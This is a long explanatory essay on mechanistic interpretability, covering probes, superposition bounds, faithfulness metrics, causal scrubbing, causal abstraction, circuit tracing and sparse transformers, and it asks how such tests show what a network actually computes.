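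This shows that the transformer hadn't learned something it could easily turn into Newton's law, but it doesn't show that its orbit predictions were a fluke. A planet's path barely depends on its own mass, although the force on it is proportional to that mass. A network can therefore predict orbits very well without tracking every quantity in Newton's formula, much as Kepler described the planets' ellipses without a theory of gravity.

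In the 2025 tests, Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict Othello moves and then trained them further to draw the board. The boards often contained mistakes, but the mistakes frequently didn't change which moves were legal. The networks may have kept just enough of the board to choose a legal move. This is consistent with the good performance of Li and colleagues' network on the earlier tests, which covered the task it had trained for. The newer tests examine how well a network can use its knowledge on other tasks.

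These behavioural tests resemble Harnad's standard, because they check whether the network can do what a system with a map or a board could do. They can expose a failure that a probe misses. But they don't show what the transformer does with the location that a probe can read, or how it finds the shortest route without a coherent map.

### Storing features and computing with them

Superposition gives a mathematical reason to expect a gap between what a layer holds and what a network does with it. Let m be the number of features and n the number of units in a layer. If only a few features are present at once, the number of units needed to store them grows only as fast as log m. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that computing with features takes much more. For a broad class of tasks that produce m new features, the number of units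 must grow at least as fast as

√(m log m),

and the number of weights at least as fast as m log m.

A counting argument shows why. Suppose a network has to put m features into a new order. There are m! possible orders, and each needs different weights, so the weights must be able to hold at least log₂(m!) bits, which is close to m log₂ m when m is large. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the number of weights must grow at least in proportion to m log m. Two neighbouring layers of n units each have n² weights between them, so n must grow at least as fast as √(m log m).

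For a million features, log₂ m is about 20 and √(m log₂ m) is about 4,500. The actual numbers of units also depend on constants that these formulas leave out, but the comparison shows how quickly the gap grows. The bound can't be improved by much, because Adler and Shavit designed networks that compute m features with a number of units that grows as √m log m. Each of those features is present when two particular input features are both present.

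A layer can therefore store far more readable features than the next layer could use. The theorem doesn't establish how many unused features a trained network contains, and training may discard many of them. But it does mean that researchers can't treat a long list of features they can read from a layer as a list of the steps in a computation.

### Looking at the weights instead

In *Activation Space Interpretability May Be Doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) argue more generally that methods which break activations into parts are likely to find features of the activations rather than the features that the network's computations use. Activations depend on the data as well as the weights, so they reflect patterns in the data whether or not the network uses those patterns. Heap and colleagues' random networks are an extreme example, because all the structure in the features found in them must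 come from the text or the network's basic design.

A partial remedy is to imitate what a layer does rather than reconstruct its output. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares the two approaches on a network designed so that the right answer is known. In part of each layer, the output is the sum of a few vectors, one for each active unit. A sparse autoencoder is used to recover these vectors from the output alone. A transcoder, a similar small network, learns to produce the output from the layer's input. On average, the transcoder's vectors were 53% more similar to the true ones than the autoencoder's were. Using the input as well as the output evidently helps, at least in a network designed to be easy to analyze.

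Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, try to split a network's weights directly into components that add up to the original weights. The network should need as few components as possible for any one input, and each component should be as simple as possible. They tested the method on small networks whose workings they already knew.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) made the method more practical in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. They write each matrix of weights as a sum of very simple pieces, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. For each input, a small extra network gives every piece an importance g between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the piece by

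g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 always keeps its full strength. One with g = 0 may have any strength from nothing to full, so it can earn that score only if its strength makes no difference to the output. Training rewards low importance scores, as long as the network still gives the same answers.

In the three-bit network, this method should assign zero importance to the weights that carry c into the copy unit, because removing them never changes the output. It should assign high importance to the weights that compare a and b, although no probe can find a or b in the hidden units. The method itself tests whether the network uses each piece, whereas a probe or an autoencoder needs a separate experiment for that. But its results depend on which inputs researchers try, since a piece that seems useless may matter for an input they left out. Researchers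 also still have to work out what each piece does.

### Measuring information that is used

Neuroscientists have tried to measure how much of the information in neurons an animal uses. Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception by Combining Statistics, Intervention, and Behavior*, proposed intersection information, the part of the information neurons carry about a stimulus that the animal also uses to choose what to do. Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017) gave a formula for it in *Quantifying How Much Sensory Information in a Neural Code Is Relevant for Behavior*.

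Let S be the stimulus, R the neurons' response and C the animal's choice. The formula relies on dividing the information that two sources give about a third variable into what both give, what only one gives, and what they give only in combination. In the three-bit network, all the information that a and b give about the output is of the last kind, since neither gives any by itself. Intersection information is the smaller of two amounts: the information about S that R and C share, and the information about C that S and R share. It therefore can't exceed I(S;R), I(R;C) or I(S;C).

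The copy unit carries 1 bit about c, but the output carries none, so the intersection information is correctly 0. If the stimulus is whether a and b differ, the comparison unit's intersection information is 1 bit, which is also right. But if the stimulus is a alone, it is 0, even though flipping a always changes the output. The measure avoids counting unused information, but researchers still have to choose the right property as the stimulus.

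*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to a version of Turing's test. More than 3,800 people took part, along with GPT-4 and GPT-5. The judges saw two answers to a question about a short story, one by a person and one by a GPT model, and had to say which was which. Zhao and colleagues measured how well simple features such as length, spelling mistakes and punctuation revealed the author. They then calculated whether judges relied on the informative features (overlap) and whether judges linked those features to the right author (alignment).

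When asked to find the human answer, GPT-4 relied heavily on length, which was the best clue. But it picked longer answers, even though its own were usually longer. Its overlap was 0.84, and its alignment was −0.76 on a scale from −1 (exactly backwards) to 1 (perfect). The information was present and GPT-4 used it, but in the wrong direction.

People had the opposite problem with GPT-5. A statistical model using only the simple features identified the author 92.5% of the time, but people looking for the human answer did only slightly better than chance. Harnad's standard relies on people being unable to tell a candidate's performance from a human's, but they may fail to tell the two apart even when there is a difference.

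A further weakness of intersection information is that a unit can have it without affecting the output. Suppose the three-bit network has an extra unit that also holds a XOR b but has no connection to the output. Its activation always matches that of the comparison unit, so it has the same intersection information of 1 bit. No statistic calculated from the inputs, activations and outputs can distinguish the two units, because the data for both are identical. Setting each unit to 0 in turn does distinguish them, because only the comparison unit affects the output. For studies of the brain, Panzeri and colleagues recommend using statistics to find activity that might guide an animal's choice, then changing that activity to see whether the choice changes too.

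## Can an explanation be tested by putting it in place of part of the network?

Setting the comparison unit in the three-bit network to 0 shows that the unit matters, but not that anyone has described it correctly. A harder test is to replace the unit with a substitute based on the description and see whether the network still works. Interpretability researchers already run several tests of this kind. Some test a description of what the parts do, while others would give the same score no matter how badly the researchers had misunderstood the parts.

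### Splicing in a reconstruction

The simplest test replaces a language model's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them. The model runs normally up to a chosen layer, and the later layers continue from the reconstruction. Researchers then measure how much worse the model predicts text. The usual measure is its loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word fragment that came next.

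Suppose the loss is normally 3.0 and rises to 3.2 with the reconstruction in place. To put the rise on a scale, researchers also set all the activations at that point to zero, which might raise the loss to 10.0. The fraction of loss recovered is then

(L_zero − L_splice) / (L_zero − L_original) = (10.0 − 3.2) / (10.0 − 3.0) ≈ 97%.

The score is this high mainly because zeroing the activations is so easy to beat. A loss of 10.0 means the model typically gives the right fragment a probability of 1 in 22,000, little better than picking at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. If using the average activations instead of zeros had given a loss of 5.0, the same autoencoder would have scored 90%.

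The remaining 0.2 may also represent a large loss of ability, because lowering a language model's loss by that much takes a great deal of extra training. If each doubling of training compute reduces the loss by 3.4%, a rise from 3.0 to 3.2 undoes almost two doublings, so the spliced model predicts text only as well as one trained with just over a quarter of the compute. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, made this conversion for OpenAI's GPT-4. Their autoencoder had 16 million features and recovered 98.2% of the loss, but with it in place GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

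A splice is only partly like an artificial heart, because the earlier layers still compute the result and the autoencoder only has to copy it. An autoencoder that returned its input unchanged would score 100%. Allowing only a few active features makes the test harder, but Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder of unlimited size could give every possible activation vector its own feature. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time and reveal no structure. Shuffling the labels that researchers had given to the features would not change the score either. In the network version of Harnad's hierarchy, splicing is a T2/T3 test of the original network with one copied layer, run on a sample of text.

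### Keeping a circuit and removing the rest

Researchers can also remove every part of a network they think a task doesn't need and see whether the rest can still do the task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried this on GPT-2 small with a task called indirect object identification, in which the model has to name the person who is being given something. If the text says that Mary and John went shopping and stops after "John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The model has 144 attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads that seemed to follow a simple procedure. Some heads detect which name appears twice, others steer attention away from that name, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

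The researchers removed a head by replacing its output with its average output over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. The average contains no information about which name is repeated, but it keeps what the sentences share, such as the fact that a name should come next.

They measured performance by subtracting the model's score for the wrong name from its score for the right one. Let F(M) be the average difference for the whole model and F(C) the average for the circuit. F(M) was 3.56, a difference that makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The gap |F(M) − F(C)| was 0.46, or 13% of F(M), so the circuit's faithfulness was 87%.

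Faithfulness can miss parts that duplicate one another. If a model has two identical circuits and needs only one of them, either circuit alone will score 100%. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. Removing any set of heads K from the circuit should have the same effect as removing it from the whole model, so

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should always be small. In the example of two identical circuits, let C be one of them and let K be all of C. Nothing is left of the circuit, but the model still works, which exposes the missing duplicate.

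When Wang and colleagues removed all the heads in GPT-2 that normally copy the name, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added these backup heads to their circuit, which then passed when they removed heads at random or one type at a time. But when they searched for the sets of heads whose removal would produce the largest gaps between the circuit and the full model, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score.

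Their last requirement, minimality, was that every head in the circuit must make a difference in at least some situation. For each head, they looked for a set of other heads to remove first, so that then removing this head would noticeably change the circuit's performance. All 26 heads passed, though for some the change was only about 1% of the original score.

Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that work against the right answer. Its gap from the whole model was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, but the tests that removed heads at random or by type showed it was less complete. If they had relied on faithfulness alone, they would have preferred the worse explanation.

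Wang and colleagues' best evidence for the description itself came from testing a prediction. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause more errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gave the milk away, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, this happened only 0.4% of the time. They admit that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

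The 87% figure also depends on how researchers remove the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways. They removed individual connections instead of whole heads, took replacement activations from a single other sentence instead of an average, or removed heads at every position in the text instead of only at the positions the circuit left out. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Removing connections at specific positions, which fits Wang and colleagues' hypothesis best, gave a median well above 100%, so the circuit usually favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

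A circuit's faithfulness score can also depend on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the whole model's scores on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit is 100% faithful if we average first and then divide, even though it doesn't match the model on either sentence. If we divide first, the circuit scores 75% on one sentence and 200% on the other, for an average of 137.5%. Miller and colleagues similarly found that the circuit in GPT-2 matched the model fairly well on average but often not on individual sentences.

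They also found that when John was the giver, sentences that introduced the names as "John and Mary" scored consistently higher than those with "Mary and John". *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for four circuits an automatic method found in GPT-2. All four scored higher on the first order, including the one the method found using only sentences with the second.

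Miller and colleagues conclude that how researchers remove activations is part of the definition of the task. Setting activations to zero also destroys the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include whatever produces that information. Replacing them with an average preserves the information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. Both tests are reasonable, but they have different answers, so a faithfulness score means little unless researchers say which one they used. Either way, the score is a t1 result, because it covers one task, and the candidate that passes is made of the network's own parts.

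### Swaps that should make no difference

Wang and colleagues' circuit would have been just as faithful if they had misdescribed what every head in it did. Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, also tests those descriptions. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues present it in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* as a way to evaluate hypotheses about what information each part of a model holds and how the model combines it. Such a hypothesis implies that researchers can swap certain activations for others without affecting the model's behaviour, as Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* explains.

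Take the hypothesis that the comparison unit in the three-bit network holds whether a and b differ, and that the copy unit is irrelevant. The test has five steps:

1. Choose an input, such as a = 1, b = 0, c = 1. The network's normal output is 1.
2. Pick another input at random in which a and b also differ, such as 0, 1, 0. Give the comparison unit the activation it has for that input.
3. Pick any input at all for the copy unit, and give it the activation it has for that one.
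4. Run the rest of the network and compare its output with the normal one.
5. Repeat this for many inputs.

The output never changes, so the hypothesis passes. If a researcher instead thinks the comparison unit holds a, the second step allows any input with the same a, whatever its b. Half of these inputs have a different b, which flips the output, so the network gives the wrong answer half the time and the hypothesis fails.

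In a deeper network, the procedure works backwards from the output. After picking a substitute input for one part, it picks substitutes for the parts that feed into that part, and it treats every path through the network separately. Miller and colleagues point out that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the full test is often impractical. Redwood's researchers applied causal scrubbing to a small language model that continues repeated patterns and to a network that checks whether brackets are balanced.

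A vague hypothesis can pass causal scrubbing too easily. If a researcher claims only that each part depends in some way on the whole input, the procedure can replace each activation only with itself, so nothing changes. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) similarly notes that every circuit counts as an interpretation of itself, though not a very useful one. Passing is better evidence for a hypothesis that allows many different swaps. Causal scrubbing comes close to a T4 test, usually for a single task, because it checks claims about what the internal parts do.

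### Swaps that should change the answer

Researchers can also predict that a swap will produce a particular wrong answer. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with addition. A simple algorithm for adding two-digit numbers adds the ones digits, adds the tens digits, and records in a third variable whether to carry a 1. It carries a 1 for 27 + 64 but not for 18 + 11. If we run the algorithm on 27 + 64 but take the carry variable from 18 + 11, it gives 81 instead of 91.

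Now suppose a researcher thinks that certain activations in a language model play the part of the carry variable. She runs the model on both sums, copies those activations from the second run into the first, and lets the model finish. If it answers 81, it has matched the algorithm. Researchers call this an interchange intervention, and they score a proposed match by its interchange intervention accuracy:

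accuracy = (swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer) / (all swaps tested).

If the accuracy is 100% for every swap that the theory allows, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a general theory of interpretability, where the goal is to find understandable algorithms that faithfully simplify what a network does. A perfect match is a T4 result for that task, at the algorithm's level of detail.

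The researcher first has to find the right activations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes a network that looks at two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs match or both differ. An obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair, then checks whether the two results agree. No group of individual units corresponded to those two intermediate results, but the researchers found directions in the space of activations that did. They found them by training a rotation of that space to make as many swaps as possible give the answers the algorithm predicts.

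### When almost any algorithm fits

Causal abstraction allows maps between network and algorithm other than rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if researchers allow any reversible map, however complicated, almost any algorithm for a task fits almost any network that can do the task. They assume that the possible inputs are countable, that different inputs always produce different activations, that each layer's activations can be set to produce any possible answer, and that the network has enough layers and units to match the algorithm's steps. Language models satisfy these assumptions at least approximately.

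The proof relies on every input having its own activations. A complicated enough map can therefore work out the input from its activations, and then calculate any variable in the algorithm from the input. After a swap, the map can convert the result into activations that make the network give the required answer, so the map carries out the algorithm and the network does little more than output the result.

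Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They trained complicated maps to match Pythia language models to an algorithm for the indirect object task, and the maps reached 100% accuracy even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. One of the models began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most powerful map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training. Rotations came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained.

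*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* replies that such a match is still informative, since it shows which changes to the network will produce which answers. It accepts the match as a minimal kind of implementation, but denies that every implementation is a good explanation. We usually also want to predict what a system will do with new inputs or after further training. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match and whether two faces match. If she uses the algorithm for comparing pairs, she should also be able to tell whether two arrows point the same way, as long as she can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. A map built specially for shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this.

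Sutter and colleagues agree that their theorem does not guarantee that a map can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs. One of their experiments used an algorithm that starts by copying the first object. No map they tried for it did better than about 50%, although a suitable map should exist. But they measured their perfect scores on sentences they had not used to train the maps, so success on more sentences of the same kind is not enough. The better reply is to require success on different kinds of input and to test the map on untrained networks as a control.

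Another reply is to allow only simple maps, on the grounds that a network's own layers read activations through weighted sums. The 2025 proof does not apply under this restriction, but *Parasite Features* shows that a simple map can also mislead. Sutter and colleagues tested the absurd rule that male subjects take singular verbs and female subjects take plural ones, so "the man" is followed by "is" and "the woman" by "are". The language model Pythia-1B does not follow this rule, but they found a linear map that made the model appear to follow it in interchange interventions.

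Two activations are enough to show how this works. Let g be −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, and suppose that the later layers ignore it when they choose the verb. Let s control the verb, which is plural when s is above zero. Both subjects are singular, so s is −1 for each. Now describe the same two activations with new coordinates:

u = g and w = s − g, so that s = u + w.

The man's sentence has u = −1 and w = 0, and the woman's has u = 1 and w = −2. Copying the woman's u into the man's sentence makes s equal 1 + 0 = 1, and the verb becomes plural. Copying the man's u into the woman's sentence makes s equal −1 − 2 = −3, and the verb stays singular. Both results fit the absurd rule, although the network never uses gender to choose a verb. The new coordinates connected an activation that identifies the subject's gender to one that controls the verb.

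Sutter and colleagues call such a connection a parasite feature. They found a less obvious one in how Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers. Earlier researchers had used rotations to look for the carry variable and failed to find it. A slightly more flexible linear map seemed to find it, since swaps changed the tens digit as predicted. But when Sutter and colleagues removed the two dimensions the map had found, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model apparently didn't need this supposed carry variable to add.

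This removal test is a useful but not decisive check on interchange interventions, because other parts of a model can sometimes take over from those removed, as the backup heads did in GPT-2. Sutter and colleagues therefore also plotted where the model's ordinary activations lay. For the real rule that plural subjects take plural verbs, the activations for sentences with plural subjects already lay in the region that produced plural verbs. For the parasite features, the activations for ordinary inputs all lay in a region where the output stayed the same, and only the swaps moved them out of it.

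*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) works out which changes of coordinates preserve the soundness of a match between an algorithm and a network. It assumes the match is sound, so it can't be used to check whether a given match is a parasite.

### Replacing most of the layers' processing

A transcoder learns to produce a layer's output from that layer's input, so unlike a spliced autoencoder, it has to do the layer's work itself. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used this approach in *Circuit Tracing* to replace a large part of a language model at once. Each layer of a transformer usually contains attention heads and a block of ordinary units called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The researchers kept the attention heads and replaced all the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can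 contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

The largest version for an 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active for each word fragment. The replacement model gave the same most likely next fragment as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The test used only prompts where the original predicted the next fragment correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest predictions. One reason for the mismatches is that each layer of the replacement model receives slightly wrong results from the layers before it, so errors build up. The replacement model as a whole is meant to be a T2/T3 match, giving the same outputs as the original on any text, but it fails on half of this sample.

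Ameisen and colleagues wanted to study the original model's computation, so they also built a local replacement model for each prompt they examined. Let y be the true output of an MLP on that prompt and ŷ the transcoder's version. They calculate the error e = y − ŷ by running the original model, and then add it back:

ŷ + e = ŷ + (y − ŷ) = y.

They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much information moves between each pair of positions, at their values in the original. The local model's outputs then match the original's exactly, but they would match whatever ŷ was. Even if the transcoder always returned zero, the error term would supply the entire output. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes the local model as preserving the original MLP outputs by correcting the reconstructions.

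Measuring how much of the computation passes through features that someone can examine is more informative. Ameisen and colleagues draw a graph for each prompt, with features and error terms as nodes, and calculate what share of the influence on the output traces back to the words of the prompt instead of to error terms. In one example, the share was 61% with a cross-layer transcoder and 37% with a separate transcoder for each layer. In another example, the prompt used scrambled letters to request malicious software, and almost all the nodes above the scrambled words were error terms. The graph therefore could not show why the model refused, even though the local model's output was exactly right.

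Fixing the attention patterns hides other steps. Suppose a passage mentions Aunt Sally and later stops just after "Aunt". A language model can predict "Sally" by finding the previous "Aunt" and copying the word that followed it. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, another Anthropic model, shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not how the model found it. Ameisen and colleagues found that this omission made their graphs essentially useless in many cases.

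An exact match on one prompt covers even less than T1, which requires a match on a whole task. Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the local model also works the same way as the original by changing a feature in both and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. This is closer to a T4 test, which the local model passes only roughly and only over a few layers.

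Some of the differences may come from the design of the cross-layer transcoder. Suppose that in the original model feature A switches on feature B, which switches on feature C. Because a transcoder feature can write to several later layers, A can produce the effects of both B and C directly. The outputs are the same, but removing B would stop C in the original and not in the replacement. *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* demonstrates this shortcut in a small logical network whose workings the researchers knew. The usual penalty on active features can encourage the shortcut, which may need fewer of them. The same study found early signs of the problem in real language models, where cross-layer and ordinary transcoders sometimes gave very different accounts of the same behaviour.

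## Has anyone rebuilt a network's ability from an understanding of how it works?

Anthropic's transcoders can do much of a language model's processing, but a training program set their weights, so nobody had to understand the model's methods to build them. Engineers, by contrast, design Harnad's artificial heart from a hypothesis about how real hearts pump. Some researchers have similarly rebuilt small parts of neural networks by choosing the weights themselves. Others have built systems that extract a program from a network or write one to imitate part of it.

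### Curve detectors set by hand

InceptionV1, a network from Google, sorts photographs into categories. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes units in one of its early layers that respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each unit responds to curves at one orientation, and together the units cover all 360 degrees.

The network builds these curve detectors in stages. Units in the first layer respond to edges at a particular angle in a small patch of the picture. Units in later layers combine those responses to detect lines and rough curves, and units further on combine these to detect well-defined curves. The connection from a rough curve detector to a full one has 25 weights, one for each position in a five-by-five grid. The large positive weights lie along the shape of the curve, so the full detector receives a large input when the rough detector is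 active at successive points along that curve.

To test this account, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues built their own curve detectors from scratch in *Curve Circuits* (2021). A small Python program filled in the weights of hundreds of units over five layers, according to Olah's 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*. Rohin Shah, summarising the work in the Alignment Newsletter, adds that the person who set the weights did so without looking at the original network. The circuit has about 50,000 weights, but much of it repeats one pattern at different angles. Shah estimates that this repetition reduces the amount to understand by a factor of about 50, to the equivalent of 1,000 weights.

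Cammarata and colleagues compared the two sets of detectors on artificial curves of various radii and orientations, and found roughly the same activations. Shah notes that the hand-made detectors worked less well on colours and textures.

The evidence that the hand-made curve detectors worked inside InceptionV1 is weaker than the evidence that they resembled the originals. They matched the originals on artificial curves, but testing whether the rest of the network could use them requires putting them into it and measuring how well it still sorts photographs. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, writes in *200 COP in MI* that this was done and that it "(mostly)" recovered the original performance. But he gives no figure, and he warns that his post may contain errors because he specialises in language models. He also lists how much of the performance hand-coded curve detectors can recover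 as an open problem.

Even a perfect replacement would cover little of what InceptionV1 does. The researchers had studied ten curve detectors in a network with about 10,000 units. Olah said his team understood about 3,000 of those units quite well. The researchers had also missed some curve detectors, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find more. These filled gaps in the known set and were not apparent from examining one unit at a time.

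### Networks turned into Python programs

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the whole process for small recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a list one item at a time and carries a set of activations, its hidden state, from each step to the next:

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)

yᵢ = g(hᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the current item, hᵢ the new hidden state and yᵢ the output. The system, called MIPS, searches for the smallest network that can learn a task perfectly, records its hidden states, and looks for a pattern in them.

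In a network that adds two binary numbers, 10,000 recorded hidden states fell into four tight clusters, which can stand for the four combinations of two bits. There are 4! = 24 ways to label the clusters 00, 01, 10 and 11. MIPS tries them all and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. It then tabulates how the bits change with each input and looks for formulas that fit the table. If b is the carried bit and c and d are the next digits of the two numbers, the formulas for addition are:

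output = b XOR c XOR d

new b = 1 if b + c + d > 1, and 0 otherwise

This is the method children learn for adding on paper, applied to binary numbers. With the lowest digit first, 3 is 1, 1, 0 and 1 is 1, 0, 0. The program adds the first digits, writes 0 and carries 1. It adds the carried 1 to the second digits, writes 0 and carries 1 again. The third digits are both 0, so it writes the carried 1. The answer, 0, 0, 1, is 4.

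When a task involves whole numbers, MIPS looks for evenly spaced hidden states. The values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5, because each value is 1.5 times the whole number, plus 0.2.

MIPS produced a perfect program for 32 of 62 tasks, or 52%. The share would have been lower if Michaud and colleagues had kept the tasks that their networks failed to learn perfectly. Sometimes MIPS failed because noise in the hidden states put a few wrong entries in the table. In other cases, such as finding the most frequent number in a list, the network stored information as continuous quantities that MIPS could not convert into bits or whole numbers.

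Each network had only one ability, so when MIPS succeeded, it reproduced everything the network could do. Michaud and colleagues proved that the addition program is correct for any two binary numbers. The proof doesn't cover the network, which could still disagree with the program on a pair that nobody tested. There are more than a million pairs of ten-digit binary numbers, and each batch of tests contained 65,536 examples.

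Michaud and colleagues also gave the tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, which solved 30, including 11 that MIPS had failed. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo had failed. The comparison is too old to show what current models can do. GPT-4 Turbo was given only examples of inputs and outputs, so even its correct programs could not be evidence of how the networks worked, whereas MIPS derived its programs from the networks' hidden states.

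A correct program can also be hard to understand. For the task of adding up the last five numbers in a list, MIPS could produce a correct program with starting values such as 198 and −11 and rules such as "replace a with −b + c + 190". After MIPS changed the coordinates of the hidden state, the program was equally correct, but it was now obvious why it worked, because it stored the last five numbers and added them.

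### A circuit with nine connections

Transformers are harder to analyze, partly because each unit usually has many connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, an OpenAI study, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set most of the weights to zero, keeping only the largest in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

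They then chose 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each. For each task, they removed as many parts of the model as they could, by freezing each one at its average activation, while keeping the loss down to 0.15, at which the model typically gives the right answer a probability of 86%. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predicted text equally well. Removing only a circuit's parts from the full model severely damaged the model's performance on that task.

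One of the tasks is to close a piece of text with the right quotation mark. In Python, text that opens with a single mark must close with a single mark, and text that opens with a double mark must close with a double one. The circuit works in three steps:

1. In the first layer, one unit becomes active at an opening quotation mark of either type. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
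2. In a later layer, an attention head compares a number from the current position, called the query, with a number from each earlier position, called the key. The key comes from the unit that detects quotation marks, so the head gives most of its attention to the opening mark.
3. The head copies a third number, the value, from there to the current position. The value comes from the unit that distinguishes the two types. A positive value makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative value makes it predict a single one.

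Some made-up numbers show how the second step works. The head gives each position attention in proportion to e^(query × key). If the query is 1, the key is 5 at the opening mark and the key is 0 at nine other positions, the opening mark receives

e⁵ / (e⁵ + 9) ≈ 148 / 157 ≈ 94%

of the attention. If the value is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 everywhere else, the head's output is +0.94 or −0.94.

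The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and anyone could write a short program from its description. But training set the weights, and Gao and colleagues then removed what the task didn't need, so the circuit is very readable but is not a reconstruction like the curve detectors. They also say that their method of removing parts is an imperfect measure of faithfulness, and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing.

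Their account of a second circuit passed a more impressive test. This circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, since a list inside another list needs two. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the preceding text. A high average activates another attention head, which makes the model predict two brackets.

Averaging is a poor way to count brackets because the average falls as the list gets longer. Two opening brackets in 10 word fragments give an average of 0.2, but two in 100 give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would leave out the second closing bracket in a long enough list, and it did. Long lists caused the same mistake in ordinary transformers of similar ability. The researchers could also make the model add an unnecessary bracket by putting extra opening brackets in a comment before the list. Studying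 the circuit let them predict failures that tests on short lists alone might have missed.

Gao and colleagues chose these two circuits because they were among the simplest, and spent roughly a day of a researcher's time on each. The parts used in the bracket circuit have at least 283 connections to the rest of the network, so the circuit would be hard to trace for someone who didn't already know the task.

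Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as equally capable ordinary ones, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights. They therefore tried to explain an ordinary model by training a sparse one alongside small networks that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's activations to indicate the other type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to predict that mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect.

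*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this work to single weights. In sparse transformers, a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights had an explanation that passed the paper's checks, far more than in ordinary transformers. This could eventually let researchers understand a sparse model without choosing tasks first. But the same weight can contribute differently to many circuits, so researchers would still have to combine the explanations of individual weights.

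### Programs in place of attention heads

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, replaced parts of ordinary language models with programs. They showed a language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, examples of how one attention head distributed its attention over several sentences, and asked for a Python function that would predict the pattern from the text alone. They scored each program by how much its pattern Â overlapped with the real pattern A:

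overlap = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â).

If a head gives 80% of its attention to one word and 20% to another, and the program gives all of it to the first, the overlap is 0.8 / 1.2, or 67%.

Hayes and colleagues then chose the best program for each head from the whole collection. For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2, that program had been written for a different head. The language model was therefore better at producing a useful collection of programs than at explaining the head it was shown.

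Next, they replaced heads in working models with the programs, starting with the heads that the programs matched best. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16%. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so in that case the loss rose by about 0.15. Programs of the wrong kind raised perplexity by more than 1,000% before a tenth of the heads had been replaced.

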